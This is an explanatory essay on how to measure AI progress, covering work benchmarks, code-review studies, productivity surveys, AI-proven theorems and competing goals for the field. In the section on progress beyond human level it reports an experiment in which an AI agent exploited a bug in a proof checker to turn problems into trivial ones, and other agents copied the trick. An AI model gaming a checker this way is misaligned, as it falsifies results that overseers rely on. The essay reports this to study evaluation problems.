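Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared these two tests with APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor.

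| Benchmark | Kind of work | Average human time | Judge | Top score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Mostly research and writing | 7 hours | Experts | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | An AI with a checklist | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly design, video and other visual work | 29 hours | Human evaluators | 4% |

Task length does not explain the differences, because models did better on GDPval's seven-hour tasks than on APEX-Agents' two-hour ones. Mercor chose tasks for APEX-Agents that were hard for models and surrounded them with irrelevant files, while GDPval supplies only what is needed. On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so METR's time-horizon curve, in which success falls as tasks take people longer, does not fit this kind of work. Current models can produce some digital art in minutes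 that would take a person hours, but they still fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 15.8% (38 projects) on the Remote Labor Index, up from 2.5% (six projects) for the best system when the benchmark came out less than a year earlier. With 240 projects, the margin of error on the new score is about five percentage points either way.

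Clients paid freelancers about $600 per project on average, and the testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per attempt. At a 15.8% success rate, each acceptable project would cost about $950 if every attempt used the full budget, not including the cost of paying someone to find the acceptable ones. That does not make the model a cheap replacement for freelancers, though it would be much better value to a client who knew in advance which projects suited it.

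GDPval's 74% is a February figure, and newer results are hard to compare with it. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs GDPval's tasks on newer models and found that GPT-6 Astra was more efficient than Claude Fable 5.1, needing 24 turns per task compared with 60. But the company's version, as Brand and Burnham describe it, uses an AI judge to compare models with one another, so it doesn't measure how often they match a professional.

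#### Why automatic graders give higher scores

AI judges can be badly wrong about how close models are to professional quality. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety built a judge that opened and inspected the files, and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. It then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while people scored it at 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

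For example, one of GPT-5.5's clients wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice the difference, the judge has to open the model in professional software, which AI agents still do poorly.

Automatic tests have a similar problem with code. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years before, and would have accepted only 68% of those again. METR used this figure to adjust for how strict and inconsistent the reviewers were:

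adjusted score = share of AI solutions accepted / share of human solutions accepted

If maintainers would accept 27% of a model's solutions, its adjusted score is 27/68, or 40%. Even after this adjustment, scores were about 24 percentage points lower than those from the automatic tests, and maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke different parts of the program or did not fix the problem.

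The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human solutions. The true acceptance rate for human solutions could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the model in the example between 33% and 49%. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a rejected change. The study is good evidence that code can pass tests without being acceptable, but not that models cannot learn to write acceptable code.

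FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, tries to measure the second directly. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of its 150 tasks and wrote the criteria for accepting a solution. Automatic tests and a language model then apply those criteria, so maintainers don't review each answer. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero.

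In one task, the model has to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The program's output was correct and would pass an ordinary test. But the solution failed because, if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, most of the message would still go to the screen.

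Opus 4.8 scored highest on the first version, with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150. This implies a score of about 87% on the easiest 50, so the low headline score reflects the choice of tasks as well as the stricter standard.

The current version, FrontierCode 2.0, came out in October 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in Anthropic's comparison, 49.1%. The rise from 13.4% to 49.1% does not measure progress, because the two scores come from different versions of the benchmark, which Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists separately. A score of 49.1% also does not necessarily mean that maintainers would accept half of the model's work. In the first version, solutions that met every essential criterion could still lose points for style, so a model would score 48% if 60% of its solutions were acceptable and those averaged 80%.

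All these tests leave out conversation with a client, who in real work answers questions and asks for changes. Those exchanges could fix a poor first attempt or reveal that the AI had misunderstood the job. Brand and Burnham expect higher scores to mean that AI is more useful for separate tasks and that people spend more of their time planning and checking.

### What people do and report

Observational studies can cover many more people than trials. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied the activity records of tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026. It estimates that engineers who adopted Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI completed about 24% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) than they would have otherwise. The increase lasted all four months, so the novelty of a new tool probably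 doesn't fully explain it.

Nobody assigned the tools at random, however. Engineers who were already submitting two or more pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who had submitted none. The estimate can separate the tool's effect from such differences only if they were recorded. Pull requests are also an imperfect unit of work, because an engineer who splits one change into two doubles the count without producing more. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that the count does not measure value.

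Studies of AI coding tools use so many different measures that their results are hard to combine. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) found 187 in their systematic review, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, although a typical study used about five. Most reported effects were positive, but neutral and negative results were more common when researchers used objective measures or statistical tests than when they asked for opinions.

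METR (2026) tried to improve on ordinary surveys by asking 349 technical workers separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

Gains in speed and gains in value can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on an analysis. With AI it takes 30 hours, and she spends the other ten building an interactive display that would have taken 80 hours by hand. She has done 120 hours' worth of work in 40, a threefold gain in speed. But if the display is only as useful to the project as four more hours of analysis, the value of her week has risen by 10%. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own estimates of engineers' output, since without AI the engineers would have built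 less or built something different.

METR has reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Its own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

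Scientists also report large time savings from AI. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science* (September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that AI has moved the bottleneck to later stages of research, such as testing and checking.

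If they are right, hours saved overstate the gain in scientific progress. A biologist who produces ideas twice as fast but has the same laboratory will not make twice as many discoveries, although she may choose better experiments. The survey cannot show how often that happens. It also relies on self-reports, which may be inaccurate, and Google has a commercial interest in the results.

#### AI's share of AI research

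Anthropic measures AI's role in its own research by the share of the work that AI leads. In September 2026 it estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, so an error in how they judge whether AI led the work could affect the whole series.

A share of the work is also not a gain in speed. Suppose the 26% is a share of the human time that the research used to need, that Claude's part now takes no human time at all, and that people do the rest at their old pace. Then:

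research speed = 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times the old speed

The true figure would be lower if supervision took much time, and higher if Claude also helped with the work that people led. The share could rise without any gain if Claude led many extra experiments that were not worth running before. The steep increase since February is good evidence that Anthropic delegates much more to Claude, but weaker evidence of how much faster its research has become.

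#### How people use benchmark scores

Practitioners seem to know that scores are an incomplete guide. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks in their work or decided not to. All groups used scores as a sign of which models were better. Academics generally accepted public benchmarks as measures of research progress, but people who built products or worked on policy often found them inadequate for important decisions. They complained that benchmarks had unclear goals and did not reflect real use.

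Nineteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and the models of 2024 were much weaker than today's. But the division makes sense. Researchers can compare methods using only a ranking, while a company deciding whether to let a model answer its customers needs to know how often it will fail on their questions.

### Problems with no answer key

An unsolved mathematical problem avoids some weaknesses of a benchmark, because its answer cannot be in the training data and there is no answer key that could contain mistakes. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), along with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in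 every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians did not settle the three-dimensional case until 2025.

A result from November gave the exponent of matrix multiplication, which determines how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices, the grids of numbers being multiplied:

number of operations ≈ size^exponent

The method of multiplying matrices taught in schools has an exponent of 3, so doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the work by eight. Decades of research had reduced the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that OpenAI's models proved it is exactly 9/4, so doubling the size multiplies the work by about 4.8. A test with an answer key based on expert opinion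 would have scored 9/4 as wrong.

These results are very strong evidence of capability, because many excellent mathematicians had worked on the problems for decades without solving them. Unlike a high score on exam questions, a proof is useful even if the system that found it fails at everything else.

However, solved problems are a poor way to track the rate of progress. A company can publish its successes without disclosing how many problems its models attempted, how much computing they used or how much people guided them. A model that solves one famous problem in ten attempts and another that solves one in a thousand would look the same. Counting solutions does not help much either, because some are harder than others, as was true of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October. Later models also cannot repeat the test, because the published proof may be in their training data.

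Mathematics is also unusually suited to AI because a computer can check a proof, and work such as teaching or management has no equivalent check. The results are therefore weaker evidence about work whose quality a person has to judge, as METR's developers and the freelancers' clients did.

#### Proof and understanding

Mathematicians disagree about how much such proofs advance their subject, partly because they disagree about its purpose. William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians are trying to improve how people understand mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of this. His example was the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough for any map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by using a computer to check a huge number of cases. Thurston thought the controversy that followed arose because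 people wanted to know why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the proof.

On this view, a computer-checked proof that nobody can understand settles a question without giving mathematicians an idea they can use elsewhere. Lean confirms that each step follows from the others but does not identify which steps matter.

An answer can change what mathematicians do even if they don't understand its proof. Nobody now needs to look for a way to multiply matrices with an exponent of 2, and anyone can build on the local smoothing theorem. People can also study an AI's proof as they would a colleague's. According to Maier, outside researchers have re-proved the faster multiplication method that OpenAI published in October, so at least that part of the work is understood.

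Understanding new theorems also depends on having enough people to study them. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, and almost all of them answered before OpenAI released its hundreds of results. They were reporting expectations and may not leave. If many do, the number of theorems could grow while fewer people can explain them.

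Counting proofs would not measure that loss. Researchers could instead look at whether people simplify the AI's arguments, teach them, and apply the ideas to other problems. That evidence will take years to collect, and by then AI may be writing many of the simpler proofs too.

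## What should count as advancement in AI

AI researchers disagree about what counts as progress partly because they disagree about the purpose of their field, and each purpose calls for different measures. Some want systems that can do more or learn faster, some want to know how the systems work, and others care most about safety or about what AI does for people.

### Broader and greater capability

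The most common view is that AI advances when systems can do more things or do them better. The best argument for this view is that capable systems are useful for almost any purpose. A system that can read X-rays, write software and prove theorems is useful to people whose goals have little in common, so they can all support building it. The usual long-term target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most mental tasks.

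In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", which rate a system's performance and whether its abilities are narrow or general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds for the higher levels:

| Level | Performance required on most tasks |
|---|---|
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | 90th percentile |
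| Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

One scheme that rates AI systems by performance and generality classes the Go program AlphaGo as "virtuoso" but narrow. It rates the general systems of 2024 as only "emerging AGI", the level below "competent". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme treats generality as all or nothing. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they propose five degrees of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system masters.

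*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard for AGI at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten areas of ability from a leading theory of human intelligence and gives each 10% of the total score.

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
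| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

A total of 57% can give a misleading picture of such an uneven system. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics, but an employee who could form no lasting memories would struggle in most jobs. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore proposes a family of averages that penalise weak areas. In its general form, such an average is:

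score = (average of each area's score^p)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* give weak areas more influence. With *p* at 0.5, the scores in the table become about 15% for GPT-4 and 49% for GPT-5. As *p* approaches 0, both fall to zero because each model has a zero in at least one area. That version would show no progress between the two models, although GPT-5 did better in seven of the ten areas. A table of separate scores is more informative than either kind of average.

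*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends such a profile. For each of ten mental faculties, testers would report the percentage of people a system outperforms, using a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would beat the median on all ten (0.5¹⁰). Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share would be larger, but a system that beat the median on all ten would still be stronger than a typical adult.

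Good tests are still scarce for several of the faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. The profile also leaves out propensities, so a model could outperform most people on every faculty and still lie to its users. Burnell and colleagues consider propensities essential for decisions about releasing a system.

#### Progress beyond human level

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large organisations of human experts in almost every field. The definition of progress has to work even after AI has passed human level, so the paper defines progress in capability as greater effectiveness or greater efficiency. A system is more effective if it can do tasks it could not do before, and more efficient if it gets the same results with fewer resources.

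They base this idea on the Legg-Hutter score, which averages a system's performance over every task that a computer could in principle simulate:

score = Σ 2^(−length of the task's shortest description, in bits) × expected reward on the task

The score gives simpler tasks more weight, and a task that takes ten extra bits to describe gets about a thousandth as much. No computer can calculate the full score, so researchers can use it to define progress but not to track it.

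Efficiency is easier to measure. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload is falling by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years. This would be progress even if the best systems gained no new abilities, because many more people could afford to use them.

Effectiveness becomes harder to judge once no expert can supply the correct answers, a difficulty Genewein and colleagues call the "Evaluation Problem". They describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one. The trick spread through the group, and the checker would have recorded the results as rapid mathematical progress. Some agents, however, tried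 to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

One way to test general ability beyond human level might be to have AI systems write new tests. Another is to judge them on open-ended goals such as scientific discovery, but results would be rare and slow to arrive. Neither approach is practical yet, although people can still recognise particular achievements, such as a cure that works.

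### Efficiency in learning new skills

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) separates intelligence from skill. With enough training data, a program can become strong at chess without being good at learning anything else. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, experience and how much the new tasks differ from old ones.

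Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after 50 rounds and the other after five million. A test of final skill would rank them equally, while Chollet's measure would score the first much higher. His measure is useful because nobody can test a system on problems that do not exist yet, but a fast learner is more likely to cope with them.

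The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, tries to put this into practice in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The benchmark consists of simple games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. A player receives no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The foundation compares the number of moves a system needs in a new game with the number people need. If a person finishes a level in 40 moves and a system finishes it in 400, the system has learned much less efficiently.

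People could solve all the games in testing, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. GPT-6 Astra later came close to a perfect score with OpenAI's own adapter, but it is hard to know how much of that improvement reflects better general learning. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier version of the benchmark, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's private code for colours, such as 3 for green, which nobody had given it. The foundation concluded that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC material in training.

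A developer could also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them. Chollet's definition requires testers to account for such experience, but they rarely know how much of it a commercial model has had. To reduce the advantage this training gives, the foundation now recommends making private test tasks clearly different from the public examples.

Counting moves also leaves out any reasoning between them. A system that computes for an hour before each move scores the same as one that answers at once. This makes sense where mistakes are expensive, as in a laboratory, but less sense where computing is the main cost.

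The broader objection, raised in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), is that ARC may measure aptitude for grid puzzles and little else. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. Those who define intelligence as efficient learning can answer the first criticism by using more varied tasks. For example, they could count how many corrected invoices a system needs to see before it can do a company's bookkeeping.

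#### The case for specialised systems

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) agree that learning matters most but reject generality as the goal. They argue that even people are specialists, shaped by evolution for a small set of tasks. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but ordinary chess programs easily beat him.

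Their alternative is a system that can learn to outperform people at any important task they do, and can also learn tasks people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it adapts to a new task. They think specialised systems will outperform general ones because resources spent on one task are unavailable for others.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk reply that human brains are general in the sense that, with enough time, memory and data, they could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, so in practice people can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

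That answer is fair, but it does not show that specialised systems will do better on the problems people care about. Goldfeder and colleagues rely partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every problem. The theorem covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn. Real tasks have much more in common with one another. Careful reading, for instance, helps with both law and medicine. Broad systems can also perform well, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in leading Anthropic's comparisons on both expert questions and coding.

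### Ideas instead of scores

A benchmark record shows that a method worked on one test, but an explanation of why it worked can help researchers predict where else it will work and when it will fail. For this reason, *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) argues that the field should value ideas above scores. Researchers should use an idea to predict a "signature", a pattern they would expect to find in real models if the idea were right, and then design an experiment to look for it.

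One example is mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images and their labels:

mixed image = λ × first image + (1 − λ) × second image

If a cat image and a dog image are blended with λ, the cat image's share, set to 0.7, the blend is labeled 70% cat and 30% dog. Training on such blends is meant to teach a network to change its answers smoothly between examples. If it does, the network's scores for "cat" and "dog" should each form a roughly straight line when plotted against λ. A sharp jump would count against this explanation even if the method improved accuracy. A small university group could run this experiment without training a giant model.

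This kind of progress has no obvious single metric. Researchers could record how many of an idea's predictions survived testing and whether other groups could use the idea in new settings. But someone could collect many successful predictions about trivial matters, so reviewers would still have to judge which ideas were important.

Lotfi and colleagues worry about ideas whose value becomes clear only later. They borrow the biological term exaptation, which describes a trait that evolved for one function and later serves another. Attention, a technique that lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input, grew out of research on machine translation. It became the basis of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and later helped AlphaFold 2 predict the shapes of proteins. That work won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that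 solving a great problem in biology depended on AI research having continued to include linguists.

The case is good evidence for having several research communities with different interests, but weaker evidence against benchmarks, because translation researchers used them too. Lotfi and colleagues also cite a study of 65 million papers, patents and other products, which found that small teams more often disrupted existing lines of work and large teams more often developed them. But small teams may choose different topics, so the pattern does not show that shrinking a team would make it more original.

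In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson," Richard Sutton raised a more serious challenge to putting ideas first. He argued that general methods that exploit more computing power have repeatedly beaten designs based on human insight. On this view, researchers should spend less effort on clever explanations and more on methods that scale.

Growth rates suggest that methods still matter a great deal. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, while better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. Most of the gain from algorithms came from many small changes. Benchmarks make such changes easy to find, so these estimates support research on methods more than a move away from scores. Diaz-Rodriguez would still keep benchmarks as one tool for testing ideas.

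### A theorem that nobody can explain

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether scientific progress consists of solved problems, knowledge or understanding. Larry Laudan's *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) held that science progresses by solving more problems, and more important ones, whether or not the solutions are true. Alexander Bird's *What Is Scientific Progress?* (2007) replied that science progresses by accumulating knowledge, which requires truth and good grounds for belief. Finnur Dellsén's *Scientific Progress: Knowledge versus Understanding* (2016) argued that science progresses when scientists become able to correctly explain or predict more of the world.

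All three mainly discussed natural science, but their accounts can also apply to an AI system that proves a famous theorem in a way nobody can explain.

| State of the proof | Laudan: problems solved | Bird: knowledge | Dellsén: understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has checked it | Progress only if mathematicians accept it as a solution | No progress yet | Little or no progress |
| A computer has checked it, but nobody can explain it | Progress | Progress | Some, if the result helps people predict or explain other things |
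| People can explain it | More progress, if it answers further questions | More progress, because people also know why it is true | Substantial progress |

For Bird, the check is decisive because it gives people good reason to believe the theorem. Dellsén would place most of the progress later, when someone understands why the theorem holds, but even an unexplained result may have some value on his view if it helps people make predictions. According to Maier, for example, OpenAI's proof about matrix multiplication includes a lower bound that rules out any exponent below 9/4. People can therefore predict how quickly the amount of work must grow for very large matrices, even with the best methods.

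Laudan's account is harder to apply than the table suggests, because the result depends on which problem mathematicians were trying to solve. The proof solves their problem if they wanted to know whether the theorem was true, but the main problem is still open if they wanted to know why it was true, as Thurston thought they usually do.

The same proof can also count as more or less progress in AI research, depending on the standard. Suppose the developers got it by training a larger model and cannot explain why that worked. AI can now do something it could not do before, so the field has advanced by the standard of Genewein and colleagues, which is close to Laudan's. Researchers have also learned that such a model can prove the theorem, which Bird would count as progress. But they understand little more about how models reason, so Dellsén and Diaz-Rodriguez would see less progress.

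Bird's requirement of truth helps in judging benchmark records. Some of the record score on SWE-bench Pro came from broken tasks. Laudan could have counted the whole score as problems solved for as long as researchers accepted it. On Bird's account, the audit that exposed the broken tasks was progress, but the part of the score that came from them never was.

### Safety relative to capability

Ren and colleagues' idea of differential safety progress, a gain in safety beyond what greater capability brings, can serve as a goal as well as a statistical measure. The main argument for pursuing this goal is about timing. Companies have strong commercial reasons to improve capability, so a researcher who works on it may only bring forward an advance that would have happened soon anyway. Protection against AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, is much more valuable before the attacks than after.

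Besides comparing safety scores at equal capability, researchers could measure the delay between the appearance of a dangerous ability and a working safeguard against it. If one ability's safeguard arrived six months after the ability did, and the next ability's safeguard arrived two months before, the delay would have improved by eight months. Someone would still have to show that each safeguard worked.

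This goal may require a different kind of research. Nguyen argues that work on general intelligence can make progress with clear operational tests even without a full theory of intelligence, while alignment depends more on clear concepts and sound evidence. Similarly, Lotfi and colleagues say the field's central question is shifting from whether machines can behave intelligently to whether they can do so while remaining aligned, interpretable, safe and governable. Benchmark scores tracked progress on the first question reasonably well, but nobody has shown that they track progress on the second.

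However, a new model can cause harm at a lower rate than its predecessor and still cause more harm in total. Suppose an old model has a million chances a year to cause serious harm and does so in 0.2% of them. Its successor does so in 0.1%, but because it is more capable, companies give it ten million such chances. Harmful incidents rise from 2,000 to 10,000 a year. Anyone who adopts differential progress as a goal therefore also needs a limit on total harm.

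Putting safety first may also delay benefits. Genewein and colleagues note that some people favour deliberately limiting the pace of AI, while others warn that this could hold back medicine, climate science and economic growth. Differential progress does not always require a slower pace, since a company can add safety researchers without removing anyone else. Safety work can also speed up useful work, because people need to be able to control a system before they can rely on it. The conflict arises when safety work cannot keep up, and someone must then decide how much risk to accept for earlier benefits.

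### Benefit to people

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of AGI gives a false impression that researchers agree on their goals. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. But according to press reports they cite, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. An addictive chatbot could help meet that profit threshold without coming any closer to the charter's definition, while a brilliant system that OpenAI gave away might never meet the threshold.

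Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals and to involve more disciplines and affected communities in choosing them. They propose that if the field needs a single overall goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings.

They also consider the reply that researchers could keep AGI as a goal and define it better, as Morris and colleagues tried to do. They accept that better definitions may avoid some of the problems, but think that one unifying goal will still crowd out others and that the term now carries too much hype to be useful. The profile from Burnell and colleagues, for example, is much more precise than most definitions of AGI, but it offers no reason to prefer an improvement in one faculty to an improvement in people's lives.

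Ruan and colleagues propose human flourishing as a primary criterion of success for AI. They regard intelligence, productivity and revenue as means to that end. They would call it a technological failure as well as a political one if societies spent trillions of dollars on AI and people's lives did not improve substantially.

The safeguards against hidden losses also apply when one group of people gains and another loses. Suppose an AI system raises the wellbeing of 90 people by two points each and lowers that of ten others by ten points each. The average rises by 0.8 points, but the system could still fail if the ten people's losses exceeded a limit set in advance.

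One difficulty is that benefits depend on much more than AI research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organisational change will do more to set the pace of AI's effects. They call for institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. If they are right, the same model could shorten waiting times in a well-organised hospital and achieve nothing in a poorly organised one, and the second result would be poor evidence of the model's quality.

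Researchers could partly separate the two causes by introducing one system in randomly chosen hospitals and studying how results varied with how staff used it. The trial would also show which organisational changes help, and on this view those changes should count as advances too.

However, benefit is a poor test for individual pieces of basic research. Lotfi and colleagues point out that Riemann developed his geometry in 1854 as pure mathematics, and that it became essential to general relativity about sixty years later. For decades, it would have scored zero in a yearly review of benefits. Benefit works better as a test of products that millions of people already use, or of a whole programme of public spending.

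### Disagreements of fact and of value

Some of these disputes could be settled by better evidence, and others would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts.

| Dispute | Question of fact | Question of value |
|---|---|---|
| General or specialised systems | Which perform better with the same resources? | Which skills are important? |
| Scores or ideas | Do benchmarks delay useful discoveries? | Is understanding worth having for its own sake? |
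| Capability or safety | How likely is serious harm, and how much would safety work reduce it? | How much risk is acceptable in return for earlier benefits? |
| Capability or human benefit | How reliably do more capable systems improve lives? | Whose lives should improve first, and in what ways? |

Suppose two researchers agree that a faster programme would bring a cancer treatment five years earlier and add a 1% chance of catastrophe, but only one of them would go ahead. No benchmark can settle their disagreement, because they already accept the same predictions. The dispute over specialised systems, by comparison, is mostly factual, and experiments with equal computing budgets could resolve much of it.

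Definitions that look purely technical also contain value judgements. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed the same weight as general knowledge and leave out physical skills. These choices are reasonable for their purpose, but a nursing home looking for a robot would make different ones. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call it a trap to present such choices as neutral.

### Who should choose the goal

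In practice, the organisations with the most computing power influence the field's goals the most. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that even leading universities have only a fraction of the computing resources that large companies have. A company can reasonably argue that it may spend its own money on the research it prefers, and researchers have good reasons to protect their freedom to pursue unpopular ideas.

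Those arguments are much weaker when other people bear the risks. Someone who never uses a chatbot can still lose a job to AI or suffer from an AI-assisted cyberattack. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues therefore want decisions about the common good to include public deliberation, room for dissent and accountability to those affected.

The public can have a say in the goals of AI research without choosing its methods. Majorities may be bad at choosing methods, since most people could not have known in 2005 that neural networks deserved support. With medicines, public authorities decide what evidence of safety a company must provide, and chemists decide which molecules to try. In AI, the public could similarly set limits on risk and priorities for public funding, while researchers decided how to meet them.

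Surveys offer some evidence of what researchers would choose. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. It found that 77% favoured designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The results of 2026 may have changed many minds about the prediction on scaling, but views on priorities may have changed less because they are mainly value judgements.

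The question about priorities also made respondents choose between goals that many people would combine. A company pursuing AGI would probably say it wants an acceptable balance of risks and benefits too. The result is good evidence that most respondents did not want AGI pursued without regard to its risks, but weaker evidence that they opposed it as a goal.

An earlier and larger survey of 2,778 researchers by Grace and colleagues found no consensus on whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. The researchers agreed much more broadly that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority. Genewein and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that a significant share of researchers favour a slower and more cautious pace.

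The public seems more cautious. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted development as fast as possible. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and "proven safe" is an easy condition to support when the question does not mention what people would give up for it. A more informative survey would present specific trade-offs, such as getting a treatment five years earlier in return for a stated risk, and would include countries that have little influence over AI research but will be affected by it.
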